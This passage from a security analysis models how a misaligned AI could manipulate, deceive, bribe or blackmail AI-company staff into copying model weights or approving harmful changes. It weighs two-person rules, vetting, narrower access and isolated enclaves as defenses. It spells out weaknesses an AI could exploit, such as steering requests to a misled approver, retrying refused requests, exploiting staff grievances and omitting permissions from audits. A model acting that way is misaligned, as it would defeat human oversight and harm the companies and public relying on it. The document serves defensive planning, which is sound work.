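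*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher rates. The study divided 101 participants into four groups of about 25. Personalized emails that an AI produced without human help got 54% of recipients to click, the same share as emails by human experts, compared with 12% in a control group. Click rates are far lower in companies' own tests. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches gives a median of 1.4% for simulated emails and 2% for simulations by phone, according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*.

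The highest of these rates is almost 40 times the lowest, and all of them measure an early step in an attack. Someone who clicks may still notice that the page is fake, or a second login check may stop the attacker. The Twitter employees in the 2020 attack went further than clicking and gave hackers their login details.

### Experts and officials

Most participants in the persuasion experiments were ordinary members of the public, and people in high-leverage roles might be harder to mislead. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.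 The researchers had planted errors in three of the suggestions for half of the physicians, whose diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower than those of the other half.

Future army officers did somewhat better in a different task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then gave them advice from a supposed AI or human analyst. The cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% for 702 civilians of similar age and education. Training in the use of AI may explain the difference, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They were right 77% of the time in practice rounds, against 52% for the civilians, so they had more reason to trust their own answers.

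The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. That is sensible if the description is true, but a misaligned AI that had passed a flawed evaluation would be described the same way.

There is little evidence on how AI influences serving officials. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews research on judges and concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Many of these tools estimate a defendant's risk and don't argue with the judge, so the finding is weak evidence of how an AI that argues would affect those decisions.

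### An engineer and a chatbot in 2022

At least one engineer at an AI company has already acted because of his conversations with a model. Blake Lemoine, a senior software engineer in Google's Responsible AI organization, began talking to LaMDA, an experimental chatbot, in the fall of 2021 to test it for hate speech. His concerns grew after LaMDA produced statements about its rights and personhood, according to BigDATAwire's *Google Suspends Senior Engineer After He Claims LaMDA is Sentient* (2022). He became convinced that the program was sentient and said so publicly in Tiku (2022), *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*.

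Google investigated the claim and found it baseless, and AI researchers widely agreed (Kahn, 2022, *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient' is ridiculous*). The company put Lemoine on paid leave for leaking confidential information and later fired him. Lemoine had also brought in a lawyer for the chatbot. He said that LaMDA had asked for one and that he had only made the introduction (Lodewick, 2022, *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*).

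Nothing suggests that LaMDA intended any of this. It was built to hold conversations, and someone who asks such a program about its rights is likely to get a fluent answer. Its answers still persuaded Lemoine, whose job was to test it, and he broke Google's rules out of concern for it. Google could respond because he acted openly, but an employee with the same conviction who kept quiet would have been much harder to find.

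The case can't provide a rate, because nobody outside Google knows how many engineers talked to LaMDA or whether others were half convinced and did nothing.

### From one person to thousands

The evidence does not establish how likely an employee is to yield on a critical step, so the calculations here use an invented chance of 0.1% per person per year. This is far below any of the click rates, because a harmful act is much harder to bring about than a click. By the same formula as in the earlier example of engineers and approvers, the chance that at least one of 100 people yields within a year is

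1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5%

On this assumption, the risk is about 10% for 100 people and about 95% for 3,000. These group sizes are the upper ends of the two estimates in the dispute over Anthropic's definition of an insider. The risk also grows over time, reaching 39% over five years for the group of 100.

Whether the risk is spread evenly makes little difference to the total. If 30 of the 3,000 people each had a 10% chance of yielding and the rest had none, the average would still be 0.1%, and the chance that at least one yields would be about 96%. But a defender who could identify those 30 would remove the entire risk by moving them to other work.

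A two-person rule reduces the risk, but how much depends on who may act with whom. If any two of the 3,000 people can act together, the chance that at least two yield in the same year is still about 80%. The AI needs only one of nearly 4.5 million possible pairs.

The same people could instead work in 1,500 fixed pairs, each responsible for its own systems. If partners yield independently, the probability that both members of a given pair yield is one in a million, and the probability that this happens in at least one pair is about 0.15%. Both arrangements satisfy a rule requiring two authorized people, but the first is more than 500 times as likely to fail.

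Fixed pairs are inconvenient when someone is ill or on vacation. A compromise would let each person act with any of ten designated colleagues. That allows 15,000 pairs, and the chance that one of them fails is about 1.5%.

The low figure for fixed pairs relies on partners yielding independently. Suppose each person still has a 0.1% chance of yielding, but a tenth of those failures come from a cause that affects both partners. A pair then fails with a probability of about one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, and the chance that at least one pair fails rises to about 14%:

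1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1500 ≈ 14%

The next table repeats these calculations with a chance per person ten times lower and ten times higher.

| What the AI needs within a year | 0.01% per person | 0.1% per person | 1% per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of 3,000 people | 26% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| Any two of 3,000 people | 3.7% | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Both partners in one of 1,500 fixed pairs, with a tenth of failures shared | 1.5% | 14% | 80% |
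| Any one of 100 people | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Both partners in one of 1,500 fixed pairs, with independent failures | 0.0015% | 0.15% | 14% |

The percentages depend heavily on the invented probability, but the order of the rows stays the same. If a tenth of failures are shared, 3,000 people who work in fixed pairs pose a greater risk than 100 people who can each act alone. Companies that rely on a two-person rule should therefore worry at least as much about what partners have in common as about how trustworthy each one is.

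### What could make people yield together

The most direct shared cause would be a single AI that advises everyone. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI. An AI whose earlier advice had all been wrong persuaded participants 21% of the time when they learned the right answer after each conversation, and 48% of the time when they didn't. If two partners separately consulted such an AI about the same request, and each had a 48% chance of accepting its advice, both would accept it about 23% of the time (0.48²).

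The questions were puzzles with nothing at stake, so the 23% is only an illustration. But people in blocking roles, such as DNA reviewers, often work without the feedback that protected some of the participants. Senior officials may also share an adviser. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* cites evidence from Lithuania that ministers use chatbots to structure their ideas.

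Pairing people with different backgrounds might protect against manipulation less than one would hope. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than humans in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups they examined. The advantage was somewhat smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, so partners may benefit more from having separate sources of information than from differing in age or politics.

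A shared grievance could have a similar effect without a common adviser, and an AI could benefit from one it did not create. If a company announces layoffs or breaks a promise about safety, many employees become angry in the same week, and partners on the same team are likely to be angry about the same thing.

Someone convinced by an AI may also repeat its argument to colleagues, who would probably trust a coworker more than a machine. If each convinced person convinced half a colleague on average, each person the AI persuaded directly would eventually lead to two convinced people in total (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), and they would often work side by side. Lemoine's belief had little support among AI researchers in 2022, but many other people have since become convinced that chatbots are conscious, according to a later note on Prater (2022), *Google’s AI chatbot—sentient and similar to ‘a kid that happened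 to know physics’*. An employee and their partner who both think a model can suffer might sincerely believe that helping it is right.

### Reports and incomplete successes

The calculations so far assume that the AI can approach everyone without consequences. In practice, a person who refuses may also report the attempt. Verizon's 2025 report, which DomainTools quotes, found that users reported about 5% of phishing emails, or about 21% if they had recently had training.

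Reporting can matter more than the size of the group. Imagine that an AI approaches people one at a time, that each has a 0.1% chance of yielding and a 5% chance of reporting the approach, and that the first report ends the campaign. The chance that somebody yields before anybody reports is

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.05) ≈ 2%

This is true for a group of 100 as well as one of 3,000, because someone almost always reports an approach within the first hundred. With a reporting rate of 21%, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

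These figures are optimistic. A report stops the manipulation only if someone acts on it before another person gives in, and organizations can miss warnings, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack. If the AI approached many people at once, there would be less time to respond. Subtle influence may also go unreported, because an employee who gets slightly slanted advice from a familiar assistant has no reason to suspect anything.

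An AI that manipulates someone may still not get what it needs. The person's permission may have expired, an alarm may interrupt a transfer, or a colleague may reverse the change. If only one in five people who yielded completed the step the AI wanted, the chance of at least one success would fall from 95% to 45% for 3,000 people, and from 9.5% to 2% for 100.

When a step takes two people, the risk also depends on how quickly the organization discovers the first one to yield. The 80% chance for any two of 3,000 people includes cases in which one yields in January and the other in November. If the organization found each of them and removed their access after a month, the AI would need two people to yield within a month of each other, and the chance of that happening during the year is about 41%. If discovery took a week, the chance would be about 15%.

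## Whether these people can be vetted

The US government vets millions of people before trusting them with secrets or sensitive jobs. Its system shows roughly what it would take to vet the people an AI might need, and how much that would help.

### How vetting works

Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, in *The Personnel Vetting Process*, divide the government's procedure into six steps, though not every job requires all of them:

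1. An agency makes a conditional job offer and, if the job involves classified information, sponsors the person for a security clearance.
2. The person completes a questionnaire, which is longer for more sensitive jobs, and may have to give fingerprints.
3. The agency checks credit, identity, citizenship and law-enforcement databases. Some agencies then let the person start work.
4. An investigator verifies the answers, collects records and, where the job calls for it, interviews the person and people who know them.
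5. An adjudicator, a trained official who was not the investigator, compares the file with written criteria and decides.
6. Automated checks continue for as long as the person holds the job.

The written criteria for a security clearance are 13 guidelines on matters such as allegiance, foreign influence, debt, drug use, criminal conduct and careless handling of secrets. Debt matters because someone who can't pay their bills may be tempted by a bribe, and a concealed affair because somebody could threaten to reveal it. None of the guidelines directly covers how easily a person believes a false message or how much they rely on AI.

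The automated checks cover seven kinds of information: terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, crime, credit, public records, and information specific to the agency. None of these would show that an engineer had spent a month following bad advice from an AI. Vetted people must also report worrying behavior by colleagues, and these reports are more likely to reveal such a problem, if a colleague recognizes it.

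### Capacity, waiting times and prices

About 5.4 million people were eligible to see classified information or hold sensitive jobs in October 2022, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of federal background investigations. DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025) reports that the agency continuously vetted about 4.18 million people and completed about 722,800 adjudications in fiscal year 2025.

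DCSA's (2025) price list for agencies outside the Defense Department took effect in October 2026. The waiting times below come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), which groups Secret clearances with other moderate-risk cases and Top Secret clearances with other high-risk ones.

| | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one investigation | $455 | $5,890 |
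| Price of continuous vetting | $83.40 a year | $83.40 a year |
| Average investigation, April to June 2026 | 57 days | 82 days |
| Average for the whole process, January to March 2026 (fastest 90% of cases) | 85 days | 148 days |

Employees of private contractors, who are more comparable to an AI company's staff, have waited longer. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives averages of 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret, again for the fastest 90% of cases. In later figures from ClearanceJobs, the investigation for a Top Secret clearance took 97 days and the adjudication of its findings took 126.

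Older official figures are unreliable for judging whether the system is getting faster. GAO found that 86% of the timeliness data it reviewed was inaccurate, and that many of the government's reported figures for 2020 to 2024 understated the delays. The council now counts all investigations instead of only the fastest 90%. Even the older measure shows a sharp improvement during 2026.

But the backlog is growing. The Performance Accountability Council's main report gives about 121,000 pending DCSA investigations for the spring quarter of 2026, while its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives more than 152,000. The two figures may cover different kinds of case. The backlog grew partly because follow-up work on alerts from continuous vetting rose from 9,000 cases to 27,000 in one quarter.

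DCSA hopes that AI will help. An official described using it to "make these little tiny decisions, and then bring that up to a human" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). Separately, 39 agencies already use a service that automatically adjudicates simpler cases. If a misaligned AI did this work, it could influence who gets access to other AI systems. The officials who review its conclusions would then also hold blocking roles.

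### What it would cost to vet each layer

The next table applies the government's prices to the three layers of access, assuming a Top Secret investigation for people in the first two layers and a Secret one for people in the third.

| Group | People | Investigations | Continuous vetting per year | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could complete a step alone | No total; price per 100 people | $589,000 | $8,340 | 148 days |
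| Would need one or two others: staff with access to weights at Anthropic and OpenAI | 250 to 500 | $1.5 million to $2.9 million | $21,000 to $42,000 | 148 days |
| The same group if it includes cloud staff | 2,150 to 3,450 | $12.7 million to $20.3 million | $179,000 to $288,000 | 148 days |
| Could only contribute: other staff at Anthropic and OpenAI | 9,300 to 9,550 | $4.2 million to $4.3 million | $776,000 to $796,000 | 85 days |

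These sums are small for companies of this size. Even Top Secret investigations for everyone in the last row would cost about $56 million, less than a third of the lowest estimate for the Coinbase breach. The true cost would be higher, because these rates exclude adjudication and the time employees spend on the process. Private companies also can't simply order investigations at government rates.

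Capacity would not be a serious obstacle either. Five hundred new cases would add about 0.4% to a backlog of 121,000, and all 9,800 employees of the two companies would add about 8%. But nobody knows how many people in other organizations could complete a step alone, so nobody can say what vetting all of them would cost.

The wait is a bigger problem than the price for a company that is hiring quickly. At Anthropic's recent growth rate of about 170% a year, a company grows by half in 148 days (2.7^(148/365) ≈ 1.5). If every new employee waited 148 days and nobody left, about a third of the staff would be waiting at any given time.

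The government's answer is to let people start work after a preliminary decision. The council estimates, from incomplete data, that about 80% of those vetted can start this way. An AI company could also allow this if it kept new employees away from the weights until the full check was complete. Otherwise, an AI could approach them before they had been fully vetted.

### Proposals for AI companies

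*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for AI staff. SL5, or Security Level 5, means protection that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the most capable governments. The standard is a preliminary draft from a nonprofit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but it doesn't bind either company.

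Under the draft, a company assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels based on the access the job gives to the most capable models and critical infrastructure. Everyone completes a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modeled on the government's longest questionnaire. The company can check the answers only against sources that a private employer may lawfully use.

| Level | Checks | Obligations |
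|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary company access) | Disclosure form, repeated every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring |
| 2 | Disclosure form | Same as level 1 |
| 3 | Disclosure form | Must also report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Disclosure form, plus interviews with the employee and references | Must also give notice of travel and accept that critical actions need two people |
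| 5 (custodians of model weights) | Same as level 4, repeated every 13 months | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

Monitoring also increases with each level, from occasional criminal checks and account audits to close observation of everything custodians do on the most restricted systems. Much like the layers, this reserves more expensive measures for roles with more leverage. Outside developers who work on critical components also get a level, so the monitoring covers them too.

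The rule on second jobs might have applied to Linwei Ding, who was discussing a senior post at a Chinese company soon after he started uploading Google's files. But someone hiding such a plan is unlikely to report it. The rule would still have made it easier for Google to act once it found out, and it might have deterred a less determined person.

Thiergart and colleagues consider private vetting inherently limited and leave open whether it can ever be enough for SL5. They treat a misaligned AI as a distinct kind of insider threat, but their draft has no measures aimed specifically at one. They suggest that companies may need help against government spies, through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers.

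The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, gave defense, energy and intelligence officials until October 3 to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting. The memorandum doesn't commit either side to any vetting, or specify which employees the government would check or against which records.

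Even a generous partnership with the government might not lead to ordinary security clearances. A clearance requires a government sponsor and a need for classified information, and most people who work on commercial models have no such need. The government could instead check names against its own records and tell the company whether there was a concern. If the company received only a yes or no, it would have trouble judging whether the concern was fair.

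Experts seem to regard vetting as useful but not urgent. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on interviews with more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society. Its agenda includes vetting adapted to AI, but not among the ten priorities rated most important. Sharing information about incidents and controlling what AI agents may do both ranked in the top three.

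### Legal and practical obstacles

Many employees of the leading American AI companies work in California, which restricts such investigations. The state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer hires an outside agency to report on someone's character, reputation or way of life. The employer must explain the report in writing and get the person's written permission. The agency generally can't report convictions more than seven years old. If a neighbor or friend says something damaging in an interview, the agency must try to confirm it with another source, unless the neighbor or friend is the best possible source. If an employer or agency violates someone's rights under the act, that person can recover at least $10,000 in an individual lawsuit.

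The law still allows a company to interview references and check records, but the seven-year limit could hide an old conviction. The law also seems to be written for separate reports, each with its own permission, which fits poorly with continuous checks. California also restricts employers' use of credit reports, but its exception for jobs with access to trade secrets should cover most people with access to model weights.

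Vetting for foreign ties is harder. About 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were born abroad, according to a 2023 estimate. The share may differ among the estimated 250 to 500 people with access to weights, but if it were similar, 175 to 350 of them would have been born abroad. DCSA charges $990 extra when a case needs international coverage, so the added cost would be at most about $350,000.

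Trustworthy records are hard to obtain. A foreign government may refuse to provide them, or may be the one the check is meant to guard against. Someone who has done nothing wrong may still be vulnerable to threats against parents who live in an authoritarian country. A company that excluded everyone in that position would lose much of its talent, and federal law generally forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026, which covered the company's own foreign employees, shows how disruptive a rule based on nationality can be.

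A broad exclusion could also give more leverage to the people who remain. If 500 people shared a job and 350 lost their access, the other 150 would have to do more of the work and approve more of each other's requests. An AI also has no nationality, so it could deceive someone from Ohio as easily as someone from Shanghai.

Foreign law can restrict background checks on contractors abroad. European data-protection rules, for example, generally let private employers handle criminal records only where a law specifically authorizes it. Cost is also a bigger obstacle for these workers. A Top Secret investigation would cost the equivalent of 8 to 12 months' pay for one of the support agents in India whom criminals bribed to get Coinbase's records. A company that uses cheap outside labor is unlikely to pay that for each worker, especially if many leave within a year.

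Volunteers who maintain public software have no employer to pay for an investigation, judge its results or repeat it. Many would probably refuse to take part if they had to disclose their debts to do unpaid work. A project could more easily confirm that a contributor is a real person. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has long relied on existing developers to vouch for the identity of new ones, often after seeing an identity document in person.

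An identity check of that kind would have been an obstacle for "Jia Tan", who gained control of XZ Utils under what was probably a false name. It would be a bigger obstacle for an AI, which would have to recruit someone to appear on its behalf. But identity checks would not stop a genuine maintainer from accepting harmful code, which is what the agent in the July incident tried to get its target to do.

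### False alarms

A test for a rare problem tends to flag far more innocent people than guilty ones. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a 2003 report by the US National Academies, gives a hypothetical example in which 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, take a lie-detector test set to catch 8 of the spies.

| | Spies | Innocent people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags them | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
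| Test clears them | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only about one in 200 flagged people is a spy. If the test were set to flag just 39 innocent people, it would catch only 2 of the 10 spies.

The figures in the table follow from three assumptions: one employee in 1,000 is a spy, the test catches 80% of spies, and it flags 16% of innocent people. The test's accuracy links the last two. The report sets it at 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would get a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen innocent person 90% of the time. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a test with that accuracy that catches 80% of spies would flag about 17% of innocent people, which is consistent with the table.

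The accuracy figure is probably too high, because the National Academies found little good evidence on how well polygraphs work for screening employees. The number of spies is invented, but if there were 100 instead of 10, the test would flag 80 of them and 1,584 innocent people, so about 95% of those flagged would still be innocent.

At the same rates, screening 500 people with access to weights would flag about 80 innocent employees. A group that size would contain an average of 0.5 spies, so about two times in three, nobody flagged would be a spy. A company that suspended all 80 would lose 16% of its most trusted staff, and some of them might return with a grievance that an AI could exploit.

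The usual reply is that flagged people should be investigated further rather than dismissed. If a second, independent check had the same error rates, it would cut the number of innocent people flagged from 1,598 to about 256 and still catch 6 of the 8 spies flagged by the first test. DCSA charges $1,139 for an in-depth interview, so interviewing all 1,606 people would cost about $1.8 million, or $230,000 for each of those 8 spies, which is a reasonable price for protecting a leading model. But the interviewers would have to be good at telling guilt from nervousness, and two checks that rely on the same signs of stress would tend to make the same mistakes.

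A 1988 federal law bars most private employers from giving their staff polygraph tests, so American AI companies mostly can't use them. The same arithmetic applies to legal methods, including software that flags unusual logins or downloads. The results are less discouraging for background checks that establish facts, because a court record of fraud is far stronger evidence than a raised heart rate.

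### When a loyal person believes a lie

The table depends on spies knowing that they are spies, and so having a secret that a test or an investigator might uncover. Someone whom an AI will deceive later has no such secret when they are vetted. They may be completely loyal, with no debts or foreign ties, and an investigator who learned everything about them would be right to clear them.

The main weakness of vetting as a defense against an AI is that people can be manipulated without being greedy or disloyal. A clearance investigator looking for those traits would have had little reason to worry about the Twitter employees whom hackers deceived in 2020, or about Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who came to believe that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient.

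Vetting can still remove some people whom an AI might bribe or blackmail, which matters because some harmful acts are hard to disguise. An AI might trick an honest employee into approving a change to a model's code, but probably not into switching off several alarms and carrying a drive out of the building. For that, it would more likely need someone who knew they were helping.

Vetting can also weaken blackmail without removing anyone. A person who has already told their employer about a debt or an affair has less to fear from someone who threatens to reveal it. This works only if employees believe they won't lose their jobs for being honest, and if the files stay secret. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records covering 21.5 million people. An AI company that collected a private version of the SF-86, the government's security-clearance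 questionnaire, from everyone with critical access would create a list of their weaknesses, which it would have to keep from its own AI agents as well as from outsiders.

How much vetting reduces the overall risk depends on how often an AI would need a willing helper. In the earlier example, 100 people each have an invented 0.1% chance of yielding in a year, so there is a 9.5% chance that at least one does. A generous assumption is that vetting removes 80% of the risk from willing helpers and none of the risk from deceived ones.

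| Share of the risk that comes from deceived people | Chance that at least one person yields, after vetting |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 8.8% |

The higher shares seem more plausible for an AI. Someone who is offered a bribe knows that something is wrong and may report it, whereas someone who is successfully deceived sees no reason to complain. If vetting made bribery harder, an AI could also switch to deception, much as Schneier's safecracker switches from bribes to threats. On that view, vetting people who can reach the weights is worth its modest price, but most of the risk would remain.

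### Jack Teixeira

Vetting also misses some people who knowingly betray a trust. Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, held a Top Secret clearance and maintained computer networks at an intelligence unit. Starting in 2022, he shared classified documents, many of them about the war in Ukraine, with acquaintances on the chat platform Discord. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

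Teixeira seems to have wanted to impress people online, a motive that is hard to find in bank records or travel histories. There was no sign of a bribe, blackmail or a foreign recruiter. But there had been a warning before Teixeira received the clearance, when local police refused a firearms permit because of threatening remarks made at school. Such remarks might suggest poor judgment, but they hardly predict a leak, and rejecting every applicant with a similar incident would exclude many people who would never leak.

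One leaker among more than five million eligible people is weak evidence of how often vetting fails. Its successes are even harder to count, because nobody knows which rejected applicants would have done harm. GAO found that the office overseeing clearances tracks whether agencies meet their deadlines but does not assess progress toward its other goals. It is reasonable to think that vetting removes dangerous people, but the government has not measured how many.

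The later warnings were much clearer. The Air Force inspector general found that colleagues had several times seen Teixeira looking at intelligence unrelated to the job. Supervisors told Teixeira to stop, but some people who knew about the behavior chose not to report it fully to security officials. The inspector general concluded that a full report would probably have led the unit to restrict Teixeira's access months earlier. Colleagues could see Teixeira reading the documents, whereas the background investigation could only estimate what a 19-year-old might do with them. Limiting technicians' network access to what their jobs required would have protected most of the documents even if no one had been watching.

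## Whether access can be narrowed and people protected

Tighter limits on Teixeira's access would have worked just as well if he had been a loyal technician deceived by an AI, because such limits don't depend on anyone's character or judgment. The alternative is to leave access unchanged and help people recognize and resist manipulation.

Narrowing access should lower an AI's chance of success because it would have fewer people to manipulate. In the earlier example, 100 people each had an invented 0.1% chance of yielding in a year, which gave an AI a 9.5% chance of succeeding with at least one of them. Cutting the group to 20 would lower this to 2.0%. To get the same result by training all 100, a company would have to make each of them 80% less likely to yield, and tests of security training have found much smaller effects. But the 20 who kept their access would have more to do, and people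 in a hurry may be easier to mislead.

### Fewer people who can copy the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) advises AI companies to reduce the number of people authorized to access the weights. This guards against both dishonest employees and outsiders who take over an employee's account. Some of the more than 30 experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to something like the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. If Anthropic and OpenAI together have 250 to 500 such people, as estimated earlier, the stricter view would require the two companies to revoke access for most of them.

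A company can avoid part of this dispute by limiting what people with access can do. Most people who work with a model don't need to read or copy its weights. They can use software that runs their tests and returns only the results. RAND thinks such restricted interfaces would greatly ease the conflict between security and productivity.

Limiting how fast data can leave the system would also help, because the weights of a leading model fill terabytes. At one gigabyte an hour, copying a two-terabyte file would take about 83 days, which gives someone time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure too. Some considered it extremely useful, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

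OpenAI has since narrowed access in several ways. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* describes a system of "information tenting", in which employees could discuss a sensitive project only after the company formally admitted them to it. OpenAI also moved some projects to offline environments and introduced fingerprint scans. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, it reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay in force even when nobody is using them, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

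The company now also has AI models search its systems for excessive permissions, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports. This is probably the only practical way to check so many accounts. But a misaligned model doing the search would learn which employees have more access than they need, and could leave a permission useful to it out of its findings.

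Secrets can also leave a restricted project through ordinary conversation. NDTV reports that people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters the company used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. In 2023 an outsider got into OpenAI's company-wide Slack channels and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI and one of Reuters' sources said the company has since restricted access to sensitive work.

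The central principle of *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* is compartmentalization, which means letting as few people as possible know a whole technique. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were concerned with theft by rivals and foreign governments. But a company worried about a misaligned AI has a reason to let more people read its code, because each reader might notice a strange change, as an outsider did with the backdoor in XZ Utils. The two aims conflict less if the company separates permissions so that many people can read the code, few can change it, and even fewer can copy the weights.

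### Isolated rooms and second approvers

The SL5 draft, which sets out how AI companies might withstand the most capable governments, goes much further. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Only software that the company had tested and cryptographically signed could run there, and nobody could write and run code on the spot.

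The rooms would follow American standards for places that hold secret intelligence, with shielding against radio leaks, interlocking doors, no wireless devices and generally no windows. Two authorized people would have to be present at all times. Anyone below the highest of the draft's five vetting levels would need a constant escort.

That last rule may be hard to follow. The draft puts every access point to the isolated network, including those in remote offices, inside such rooms. A company would so have to give many researchers the highest level of vetting or assign custodians to escort them all day. If the custodians didn't understand the research, they might do little more than Microsoft's digital escorts did.

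Critical operations on the weights would need authorization from two people, at least one of them a custodian. The company could enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person could act alone. The federal guidance behind the draft suggests rotating the duty, because long-standing partners have more opportunity to collude. It also warns about cases that call for an immediate response, which presumably include shutting down a misbehaving AI. A company might therefore require two people to release the weights but only one to cut the power.

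The danger in a large pool of approvers comes mostly from letting people choose their partners, so rotation with assigned partners is consistent with the earlier finding that fixed pairs are much safer than letting any two people act together. Suppose an AI has misled one engineer and one of 40 approvers. If the engineer chooses the approver, the AI only has to suggest the misled one. If a computer assigns the approver at random, the chance of getting the misled one is 1 in 40.

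The engineer must not be able to withdraw a refused request and try again. With ten attempts, the chance of reaching the misled approver at least once would be

1 − 0.975^10 = 22%

A refusal should therefore stand until someone has investigated it, and any later approver should be able to see it.

Since both people may believe the same false message, one of them should confirm an unusual request through a separate channel, for example by calling the supposed sender on a number already on file or asking in person. The victim in Singapore who joined a fake video call with the prime minister did this only after paying. The check takes a few minutes, but it can't help when the real sender has been misled. Two channels are also not really separate if an AI agent can write messages in both.

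### What tighter security has cost OpenAI

OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that meeting its new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Many other research jobs were still waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems. Most of these measures restrict AI models as well as employees, so the figures don't show how much cost and delay would come from narrowing staff access alone.

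The work also took people away from other projects. A quarter of OpenAI's production engineers moved to security that month, according to one unnamed person. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes an internal "code red" that mobilized more than 250 people across hundreds of systems. In November the company announced another such effort, this time with an outside security firm, in a post quoted by Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*.

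City AM reports that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. Broad access to code worried some employees, but it also supported the fairly open research culture that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep to attract staff and encourage breakthroughs. Some former staff doubt that a company in a race will keep accepting these drawbacks. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to NDTV.

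The stronger the attacker a company wants to stop, the more speed it must give up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of protection for techniques. The lowest two mostly extend ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification and controls on insiders, but is probably still workable for a normal company. The top two could restrict remote work, travel and communication, and might need government support.

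The SL5 draft would require large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. But the buildings and chips take years to prepare, so a company would have to start spending long before it knew whether it needed them.

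### Briefings and former intelligence officers

AI companies have also begun to prepare their staff for spies. In one scenario from OpenAI's training, a stranger befriends an employee at a playground, regularly brings a child along, and asks about the employee's work, according to Mint. OpenAI warns that outsiders may offer money, listen in cafes or attempt seduction. It tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office and to use privacy screens on public transit. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

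AI companies are hiring people with intelligence experience. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI put a former director of the National Security Agency on its board, and that Anthropic added a former deputy director of the CIA to an advisory council. Most counter-intelligence jobs at AI companies pay $200,000 to $500,000 a year, about 34 to 85 times the government price of a Top Secret investigation. Some security firms also coach executives to recognize when a seemingly chance meeting at a gym or coffee shop was planned.

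These briefings would help against an AI that recruited a human accomplice or offered a bribe. They seem less suited to an AI that employees already work with, which can influence them through routine requests and summaries without first befriending them outside work. No company appears to have published a test of whether its briefings work, so the best evidence comes from training against deceptive emails.

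### The UC San Diego Health study

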